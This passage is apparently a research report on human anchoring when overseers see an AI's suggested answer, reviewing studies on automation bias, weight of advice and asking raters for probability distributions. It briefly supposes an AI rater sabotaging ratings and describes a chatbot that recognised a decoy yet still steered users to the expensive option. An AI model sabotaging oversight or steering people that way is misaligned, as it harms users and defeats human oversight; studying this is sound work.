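# Asking Human Overseers for Probability Distributions Instead of Verdicts to Reduce Anchoring on AI Suggestions

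## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

People who check the output of AI systems often see another AI's opinion while they do it. Seeing a value before making a judgment can shift the judgment towards that value, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One proposed remedy is to keep showing the AI's opinion but ask the person to assign a probability to each possible answer instead of picking one.

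### One rater, several ways to reply

Suppose a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in 1932. A rater, a person paid to judge AI output, must say whether the sentence is accurate. A second AI has already checked the sentence, and the rater can see that it was labeled "inaccurate". The rater searches the web for a couple of minutes, finds one page that gives 1932 and another that gives 1934, and then has to answer.

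In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked raters recruited online to fact-check 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers to users. In several versions of the experiment, the raters could see an AI fact-checker's predicted rating, along with a warning that it might be wrong. Raters who were unsure could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions discouraged that choice and the researchers scored it as an error. To measure the AI fact-checker's confidence, they ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common rating as its answer, and calculated the share of valid runs that gave that rating. The individual human answers came with no measure of confidence.

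Many rating jobs involve giving a grade. Suppose the same rater must also score the chatbot's whole answer for quality, from 0 to 100, and the second AI's score is 80. In a similar task in *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts from universities in Taiwan scored videos of teaching on ten dimensions, first blind and then with an AI judge's score and rationale in view. A grade has no answer key, so the researchers built a reference score for each item by dropping the highest and lowest of the 12 blind scores and averaging the rest. The rater's uncertainty about a quality score can have the same kind of target, the score a panel of experts would settle on.

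The rater might answer the two questions like this:

| Form of reply | Is the sentence accurate? | How good is the whole answer, from 0 to 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Accurate" | 60 |
| Probability | 60% that it is accurate | 50% that the score is above 60 |
| Interval | (does not suit a yes/no question) | 90% sure that the score lies between 20 and 95 |
| Histogram | Two bars: 60% accurate, 40% inaccurate | 5% on 0–20, 15% on 20–40, 30% on 40–60, 30% on 60–80, 20% on 80–100 |

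A *verdict* is a single answer, label or score with no statement of uncertainty. A *distributional judgment* divides 100% probability among all the possible answers. A yes/no question needs only one number, since 60% for "accurate" leaves 40% for "inaccurate". An *interval judgment* gives a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Everything in the right-hand column could come from one state of mind, because half of the histogram's weight lies below 60 and about 5% lies beyond each end of the interval. But a rater certain of 60 would have given the same verdict.

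The second AI's "inaccurate" and its 80 are both *anchors*. An anchor is a value that a person sees before judging and that may pull the judgment towards it, whether or not it is informative. The *anchoring effect* is the difference in judgments caused by changing the anchor. To measure it here, a researcher would show half the raters the bridge sentence labelled "inaccurate" and the other half the same sentence labelled "accurate", then compare their answers. An AI's label usually carries information, so a rater who shifts towards it may be reasoning well. The most direct experiments on the proposal avoid this complication by using arbitrary numbers as anchors and no AI advice, so their findings apply to the bridge sentence only by inference.

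### Why the rater's answer matters

Developers train chatbots partly on judgments like this one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers tune the original model to earn high predicted scores. This tuning favours whatever raters endorse, including their mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, gives the example of reward models that have favoured longer responses over better ones, possibly because tired or unmotivated raters treat length as a sign of quality.

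Combining several people's ratings removes some rater error. When Jain and colleagues replaced individual ratings with a majority vote, at 5.5 ratings per sentence on average, human accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. But a vote helps most when raters err independently. If everyone who judges the bridge sentence sees the same wrong label, and it biases them all in the same direction, hiring more raters will not remove the error. The UK's AI Security Institute treats systematic human error in training signals as a research problem of its own, and its *Cognitive Science* agenda lists limited attention and cognitive biases among the causes.

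High-quality human raters also produced the reference labels that the DeepMind team used to score everyone else, and a developer who hands routine rating to an AI still needs people to train and check that AI rater. Outside the laboratory, people approve or reject an AI's recommendations before anyone acts on them. In this report, an *overseer* is anyone who judges an AI system's output for training, evaluation or approval.

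The simplest reason to show overseers an AI's view is that it is often right. The DeepMind fact-checker reached 87.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, well above the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it got 60.5% right, while the raters got 71.3%. Dataset builders also use AI suggestions as a first draft of the labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI had already filled in. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers saw a language model's suggestions while labelling deliberately ambiguous material, and the researchers describe the influence they observed as anchoring bias.

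People can hardly check some AI work unaided. The DeepMind plan gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify one, but if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real. *Scalable oversight* means using AI in this way to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the common framing, in which a weaker but trusted judge has to evaluate the output of a powerful model that nobody fully trusts. DeepMind's researchers prefer the name *amplified oversight*, because "scalable" can also refer to covering a large number of outputs. They want a person's feedback on an output to be as good as it would be if that person understood all the AI's reasons for it and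 had unlimited ability to reflect.

The DeepMind plan warns that if an AI "spoon-feeds" the rater an answer with a persuasive explanation, the rater might always defer to it, and the benefit of having a person there could disappear. Jain and colleagues want to keep people involved partly because an AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings, and a person who copies the AI's label would not protect against that.

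### Two research traditions

The idea of *automation bias* comes from research on cockpits, hospitals and control rooms. It is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, or to miss a problem the system failed to flag. A rater shows it by marking a true sentence "inaccurate" because the AI did, or by passing a false sentence because the AI raised no objection. Recchia and colleagues discuss it together with confirmation bias, the broader tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. They expect even well-trained overseers to be at risk, since a person hired to evaluate a model may assume from the start that it is very capable. The EU's AI Act also uses the term, requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). This duty applies from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and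 from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Council of the EU, *Timeline*).

Research on advice taking has a different history and a more exact measure. Its standard experiment is the *judge-advisor design*. A participant (the judge) makes a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

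weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the rater scored the chatbot's answer at 40, saw the AI's score of 80, and then settled on 60. The weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the rater ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the rater adopted it outright.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Averaging two independent, well-intentioned estimates usually improves accuracy, which is the argument for moving halfway (a weight of 0.5). By that standard, people mostly rely too much on their own estimates, a habit psychologists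 call egocentric discounting. Automation researchers worry that people rely too much on advice from machines. Both groups can be right, because the tasks and advisors differ, and we can't predict from either literature how a rater will treat an AI's label.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which applies this measure to AI advice, points out that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI's score had been 42 and the rater had moved from 40 to 45, the weight would be 2.5, even though the rater moved only five points. The paper also interprets the weight using a simple rule for combining two sources, under which it equals r / (1 + r), where r is how precise the person believes the AI to be, relative to their own first estimate. At a weight of 0.5, r is 1, so the rater trusts the AI exactly as much as their own first estimate, but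 the formula doesn't show whether that trust is justified. Averages over many people can also mislead, because a mean weight of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way or from three people in ten adopting the advice and seven ignoring it.

The bridge sentence also doesn't fit, because the label was on the screen from the beginning. Without a first estimate, the researcher can't compute a weight and has to compare groups that saw different labels.

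Verdicts cause a further problem. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a yes/no prediction before and after AI advice, and the researchers also collected a confidence rating on a seven-point scale each time. The reason for wanting more than the bare prediction is easy to see with numbers. Count the AI's "inaccurate" as a 0% probability that the sentence is accurate. A rater who moves from 80% to 60% has a weight of 0.25 and would give the verdict "accurate" both times, so the influence leaves no trace. A rater who moves from 60% to 45% has the same weight, and the verdict flips. (If the AI's label came with 65% confidence, one could equally count the advice as 35%, and both weights would come out larger.)

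### What the proposal claims

The case for distributions rests on three claims, and each could be true while the others fail. One is that giving a distribution makes raters less influenced by the AI's suggestion. A rater who gives a verdict can simply agree with the AI's label, while a rater who must divide 100% between "accurate" and "inaccurate" at least has an occasion to consider how the AI could be wrong. This is hard to test because replacing verdicts with probabilities changes how judgments are measured and may also change the judgments themselves. A fair experiment needs a group that gives verdicts and a way to put both formats on a common scale. Recchia and colleagues collected probabilities before and after people talked with a language model, but their randomised groups differed in the arguments they read and in their financial incentives, so comparing those groups cannot isolate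 the effect of the format.

Another claim is that a distribution makes doubt visible. When asked for a verdict, a rater who is 55% sure and one who is 99% sure both write "accurate", and whoever uses the label later cannot tell them apart. The need may be greater when raters see AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice withheld judgment less often and were more confident, even though the advice made them less accurate. If the advice only discourages people from admitting doubt, asking for a distribution can recover it. But if the advice removes the doubt, a rater who answers 95% will be accurately reporting confidence that came from the AI.

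The last claim is that the gain is worth the cost. The unassisted raters in the first round of the DeepMind study completed about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. If drawing a histogram took another 30 seconds, the same budget would buy roughly a sixth fewer judgments. The developer would also need a use for the extra numbers, since a training pipeline that keeps only the most probable answer discards them. The money could instead pay for other improvements, such as a second rater for each sentence or an interface that hides the AI's label until the rater has answered.

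## Do overseers anchor on an AI's suggested answer?

In most of the experiments below, seeing an AI's answer shifts people's judgments towards it. The size of this effect varies a lot, partly because researchers have measured different things. A rater may accept a wrong label (a *commission error*), move a numerical estimate part of the way towards the AI's, or miss a problem that the AI failed to flag (an *omission error*). Nearly all the recent evidence concerns commission errors and partial shifts.

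### Pathologists and physicians

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured commission errors and partial shifts on the same judgments. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The experts first judged 20 images without AI. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again while seeing an AI's estimate and the cells it had detected. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

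The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To count accepted errors, the researchers treated an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value. One kind of DNA test requires that share of tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, the expert switched from their own earlier side of 25% to the AI's. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The switches left the experts with nine fewer right answers, even though their average error shrank.

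The study measures automation bias as the share of all 560 aided estimates that were harmful switches, which was 38, or 7%. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found 6% to 11%. But the 560 estimates include many where the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong. The rate must have been higher than 7% among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

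To measure the partial shift, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts each aided estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The expert's estimate got a weight of 0.55 and the AI's got 0.44. If an expert first said 20% and the AI said 40%, the aided estimate would be about 29%, ignoring the regression's constant term. The expert would have moved less than halfway to the AI's estimate, but the change would count as a reversed verdict because it crosses the 25% line. The AI's estimate still influenced experts, though less, when it was further from the truth than their own.

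An important weakness of the study is that nobody repeated the task without the AI. People who judge the same image twice rarely give the same number, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway. The weight of 0.44 could also be too high, because an expert's second estimate and a decent AI estimate both track the true percentage and would tend to agree even if the expert ignored the AI.

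A randomised trial deals better with that problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and got the top-choice diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% and 76.1% for the other group. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

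Since only half the cases contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. If both groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the physicians given flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The trial had no group without AI, though, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

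The largest effect comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

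| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare how the radiologists did with wrong suggestions and with right ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. The researchers also supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real product, and real systems may make different mistakes.

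### Labels that an AI has already filled in

Data labelling is closer to the work that raters do for AI developers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked crowdworkers to tag 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes such as "Employers" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. The other groups saw GPT-4's tags, either as a line of text (with or without a note that they came from an AI) or as highlights on the answer options.

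The unaided crowd chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had proposed. That rose to 81–87%, depending on the display, when the crowd could see the suggestions. Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked unaided and on 38% when they saw highlights.

The suggestions also changed which themes looked common. Unaided annotators applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's tags as text applied it to 19. A health department that used the aided labels would get a different picture of why people got vaccinated.

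The researchers then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that the crowd also chose with the share of the crowd's tags that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. In the same comparison, Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, went from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's tags were the same in both cases. A developer who builds a test set by having people review a model's own output would therefore overestimate how well the model agrees with people who work independently.

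Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Annotators failed about 12% of the comprehension questions overall, with no significant difference between the groups. The aided groups weren't faster either, although they also had to rate the suggestions, which takes time. The aided groups reported more confidence in their answers.

This task has no answer key, and unaided annotators often disagreed, so the experiment can't show how many of the adopted tags were mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* used a task with known answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues showed 2,784 crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value attributed on screen to an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves to control the errors. They scored each worker on seven tables, four with a wrong value and three with a right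 one.

Workers judged about two-thirds of the values correctly. Someone who accepted every value would have scored 43%, so they were clearly not just accepting everything. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the task's rules, for example that a figure must cover the whole company. They may have missed the other 69% because they deferred to the suggestions, or many may simply not have understood the rules. It is unclear which, because the experiment had no group without suggestions.

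Schroeder and colleagues don't report omission errors separately, and Rosbach and colleagues define them but don't count them. In the tagging task, these would be themes that people notice when they work alone but leave out when the AI doesn't suggest them. Such omissions could explain some of the rise in F1, because a model loses points for every tag that the crowd chose and the model missed. They matter for scalable oversight because when a second AI points a lawyer to a few suspicious lines in a contract of several thousand pages, the most dangerous mistake may be in a line it didn't point to.

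### How far numbers move

The pathologists' weight of 0.44 is close to what other researchers have found for AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a mean weight of about 0.54 among general practitioners who saw an AI's estimates of cancer risk, and about 0.45 in a series of experiments on algorithmic advice. They put the typical weight for advice in general at about 0.3, and suggest that people may follow an algorithm's advice more readily than another person's. But the comparison is loose, because the tasks and advisors differed.

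In an experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 people made forecasts about city services. In some rounds they saw two AI recommendations, one from an enterprise system and one from a personal assistant. In those rounds, their own first forecast got only about a third of the weight in their final answer. The sample was small, but the result suggests that two AI opinions together can outweigh a person's own, which could matter for an overseer who sees the verdicts of several AI judges.

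*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) found a lower weight, in an experiment that is especially relevant here because participants gave probability distributions. In it, 118 Berkeley students divided 100% among the four options of multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from GPT-3.5 and could revise their probabilities. Zhang counted the advice as 100% for the suggested option, so a student who raised that option from 40% to 60% gave the advice a weight of one third. The average weight was also about one third.

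Whether the screen attributed the advice to an "AI chatbot" or an "expert" made no significant difference. Students gave the advice about six percentage points more weight on topics where they felt uncomfortable. Zhang estimates that they gave it less than half the weight they should have, and would have scored better if they had trusted it more.

So people who reply with distributions still move towards an AI's answer. But every student used the same format, so the experiment can't show whether they moved more or less than they would have with verdicts. The advice also came from a model that is now very old, and students might trust a current one more.

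### Studies that found little or no pull

In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) found no automation bias. They asked 132 online participants to sort distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as "bear" or "truck". For most photographs, participants could see an AI's predictions, with darker shading for the categories it rated as more likely. Each participant worked with one of three AI systems, one worse than people at the task, one about as good and one better. Participants did better with AI help than without it in all three cases, and those with the weakest system also outperformed the system itself.

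The test for automation bias was rather lenient because the researchers compared participants with someone who always copies the AI, so a person could pass while still leaning too far towards the AI on many photographs. Still, the accuracy figures are good evidence that people can use an unreliable AI well. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons: people are experts at recognising everyday objects, participants saw the right answer after each photograph, and they had to rate their confidence as low, medium or high each time, which may have made them deliberate. The last reason is similar to the argument for distributional judgments, but every participant gave confidence ratings, so the experiment didn't test whether the ratings helped.

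Physicians sometimes benefit little from an AI that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared 50 physicians who diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access can't have been copying the model's best answers, but they had a chatbot to consult and no ready-made answer on the screen, so part of the shortfall may come from how they used it.

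*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial outside the laboratory in which physicians received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. A classifier trained to distinguish these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the assessment did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against anchoring. If the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway, its influence would be hard to detect in their notes, and a few wrong diagnoses could go unnoticed among many right ones.

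Advice may also affect people's values less than their beliefs. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants made donation decisions after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. The three groups' final decisions did not differ.

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research consultancy, tested AI advice against a classic anchoring problem. For BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the UK and the US answered questions designed to trigger well-known biases. One question asked whether the number of babies born in the US each day is more or less than 100. Half the participants saw 50,000 instead of 100, and the question explained that the number was random. Everyone then gave their own estimate. (The true figure is about 9,900.)

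Among people without AI help, the higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000. The difference was only about 2,000 among people who had to consult a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. The chatbot was free to give its best guess, and people seem to have used it, so the smaller difference doesn't mean that they became resistant to anchors. In the group that saw 100, BIT's regression implies that consulting the chatbot raised the median estimate from about 600 to about 8,800, which is close to the truth. These participants had replaced a useless anchor, the number 100, with an informative one, the chatbot's guess. When BIT told the chatbot to ask reflective questions and withhold its answer, the anchoring effect fell by only about 4,000, which could easily be chance.

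In another of BIT's questions, the same influence did harm. Participants chose between magazine subscriptions, and half of them also saw a decoy, an option that was clearly worse than another at the same price. The decoy reduced the share who chose the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without AI and by about 30 points with the chatbot. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot could recognise the decoy and still recommend the expensive option the decoy was meant to promote.

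Uneven dropout weakens all these comparisons. In the group without AI, 94% of people finished the experiment attentively, compared with only 70% in the group that had to consult the chatbot. BIT calculated that some of the results, including the one on anchoring, could shrink considerably or even reverse if the people who left were as different as possible from those who stayed.

### What makes the pull stronger or weaker

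Time pressure increased anchoring in the pathology study, where the weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the ten-second countdown. The experts gave up a right answer for a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280. Their average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases the difference could be chance. Rosbach and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier research. Time limits also increased anchoring on an AI in an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, but in other experiments people under time pressure relied on automation less.

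Expertise usually reduces anchoring. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. In the pathology study, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience. Any change between the two rounds counted as some reliance, even a change away from the AI, so experienced pathologists may have scored lower partly because their estimates were more consistent. People who resist suggestions also benefit less when the AI is right. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but did not help specialists.

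The pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. An overseer's confidence after seeing a suggestion is therefore a poor sign that they judged the case independently.

In *Bias in the Loop*, workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than their demographics. Some workers had answered questions about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with less favourable views were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong values, although they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers point out that AI developers tend to like AI and may therefore be prone to miss its mistakes.

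The same experiment varied how much effort it took to disagree. Some workers only had to mark a value as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. Workers with the extra step made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values. But they rejected fewer right values, and their overall accuracy was no worse. A similar effect might arise if a rater could accept the AI's label with one click but had to draw a histogram to disagree. Asking for the histogram every time would remove that difference in effort.

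A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the first three values were all right or all wrong. Perhaps many workers didn't notice the early errors, and so had no reason to change their opinion of the AI.

That would fit the results of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In its first three experiments, people talked with AI assistants of varying reliability and learned how far to trust them only when they found out the right answers. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues gave participants the right answer after every photograph, and Zhang did so after every question, which may help explain why neither found people following the AI blindly. Overseers often have to work without such feedback. A rater who labels the bridge sentence may never learn whether the label was right, especially if the developer is relying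 on that label for the right answer.

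## When is following the AI a mistake?

Moving towards the AI's answer is a mistake only if the person moves further than the answer justifies. The justified shift depends on the AI's reliability and the person's own evidence, and for a yes/no question Bayes' rule gives its exact size.

### How far the rater should move

Suppose the rater trusts the page that gives 1932 more than the one that gives 1934, and so thinks the bridge sentence is three times as likely to be accurate as inaccurate. That is a probability of 75%. The AI's label is "inaccurate". Suppose also that the AI is right about 85% of sentences like this one, whether they are accurate or not. It would then give this label to 15% of accurate sentences and 85% of inaccurate ones, and the rater should multiply the odds by the ratio of those figures:

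3 × (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.53

Odds of 0.53 to 1 mean the sentence has about a 35% chance of being accurate, so the rater should answer "inaccurate". If the AI is right only 60% of the time on such sentences, the odds become 3 × (0.40 / 0.60) = 2, or about 67%. The rater should then be a little less sure but still answer "accurate". The rater should switch to "inaccurate" only if the AI's accuracy exceeds 75%, which is the rater's own confidence.

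If we count the AI's label as 0%, the ideal weight of advice is 0.54 for the AI that is right 85% of the time and 0.11 for the one that is right 60% of the time. A rater with a weight of 0.4 would trust the more accurate AI too little and the less accurate one far too much.

Whether a rater follows the AI on a sentence should depend on how accurate the AI is on similar sentences. DeepMind's fact-checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low, so a rater who knew only its overall accuracy would mistakenly defer to it on low-confidence sentences.

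A rater can reason well and still follow the AI to a wrong answer. If a well-calibrated rater switches from "accurate" to "inaccurate" after lowering the probability of "accurate" to 35%, the switch will be wrong about one time in three. A researcher would record those cases as commission errors, but a rater who refused to switch would be wrong nearly twice as often.

Heavy deference can work well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AIs answered quiz questions, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers. The people alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, while the teams got 81.7%. Always picking the better AI answer with hindsight would have got only about three quarters right, so the people must sometimes have been right to overrule both AIs.

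### The dispute over "anchoring bias"

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give a definition of anchoring bias that fits this account. They start from Bayes' rule and add an exponent to each part:

P(answer | evidence, AI) ∝ P(evidence | answer)^α × P(AI's output | answer)^β × P(answer)^γ

When all three exponents are 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning (assuming the evidence and the AI's output are independent once we know the answer). Anchoring bias means β is greater than 1, so the AI's output counts for more than it should. With β = 2, the rater of the bridge sentence would square the ratio 0.15/0.85 and end up at about 9% instead of 35%.

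But the researchers measured how often people agreed with the AI instead of measuring β, because agreement rises as β rises. Agreement also rises if people believe that the AI is more accurate, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean a higher β.

In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases to match that figure. Its real accuracy was 70.8% on its training data and 66.5% on new data. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers also reversed a correct prediction before showing it, which lowered the accuracy of the predictions people saw to 58.3%. People rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. The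 researchers concluded that extra time reduces anchoring.

In the second experiment, with 479 participants, Rastogi and colleagues weakened the AI by hiding from it three useful facts that the participants could see. They again advertised it as 85% accurate, although it was right only about 60% of the time. On cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, people working alone got 61.8% right. Three groups that saw its prediction got 36% to 38% right, and a fourth, which was also shown that the AI's confidence was low, got 43.8% right. The researchers took the gap between aided and unaided people as evidence that anchoring is harmful.

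Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, replied that the participants had used the information they had sensibly. They had heard that the AI was 85% accurate and had seen it perform that well in practice. Anyone who gives such an AI any weight will do worse on cases selected because it was wrong but better on cases where it was right, and the aided groups did do better on the latter. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, with or without the AI.

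How often a person agrees with the AI can't show whether they rely on it too much. Someone who thinks the AI is 85% accurate and gives its answer the proper weight multiplies the odds against that answer by 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. Someone who thinks it is 70% accurate but counts its answer twice multiplies them by (0.30/0.70)², which is also about 0.18. Only the second person is biased, but both would make the same choices in every case.

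Collins seems right about the second experiment. The effect of time in the first is harder to dismiss, because the researchers advertised the same 85% whatever the time limit. But someone with only ten seconds to study a student knows less about that student and should rely more on the AI, so the result doesn't show whether β was above 1. The statistical evidence for the effect is also weak, as Collins points out, because the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

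If the people in these experiments had been rating training data, the labels would have been wrong whoever was to blame, but the remedy would depend on the cause. A rater who has been misled about the AI's accuracy needs a better figure. If asked for a distribution, that rater would put 35% on "accurate", faithfully reporting a belief based on a false number.

### Evidence that people follow too little

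Collins goes further and argues that people usually give AI advice too little weight. He relies partly on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

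The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI, so people would have done better to copy it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which AIs with the same accuracy, 73%, helped people with different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. They classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

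Better models haven't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

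These averages may depend on whether people get feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable, for example by being shown the right answers. Experiments with such feedback tended to have better results, though the evidence is tentative. Raters who never find out whether their labels were right are in the less favourable position of working without it.

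*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true or false, and could see the probability that an AI based on GPT-4o gave to "true". These probabilities were calibrated, so a person who simply followed a prediction of 95% would be right 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants did significantly worse than they would have by following it.

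Agarwal and colleagues found that the error came almost entirely from people's overconfidence in their own judgment. People gave the AI's predictions about the right weight but gave too much to their own reading of the evidence. In the bridge example, a rater who claims 3 to 1 when the evidence supports only 3 to 2 would end up at 35% after seeing the label from the 85% AI, when the right figure is about 21%. An earlier study of radiologists instead attributed the error to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may vary with the task.

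### Too much and too little at once

People can make both mistakes within a single task. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of before-and-after probabilities. If we count any probability above 50% as a verdict of "over 21", people's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2% after they saw the prediction, while the AI alone was right 76.3% of the time.

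Participants left 78.6% of their beliefs unchanged, often when the AI had merely confirmed what they thought. The cases where it contradicted them are more informative. The AI said "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, so this answer should have multiplied a participant's odds that someone was over 21 by about 2.75. A participant who initially put the probability between 40% and 50% should then have raised it by about 24 points, but participants in that range moved by only 8 on average.

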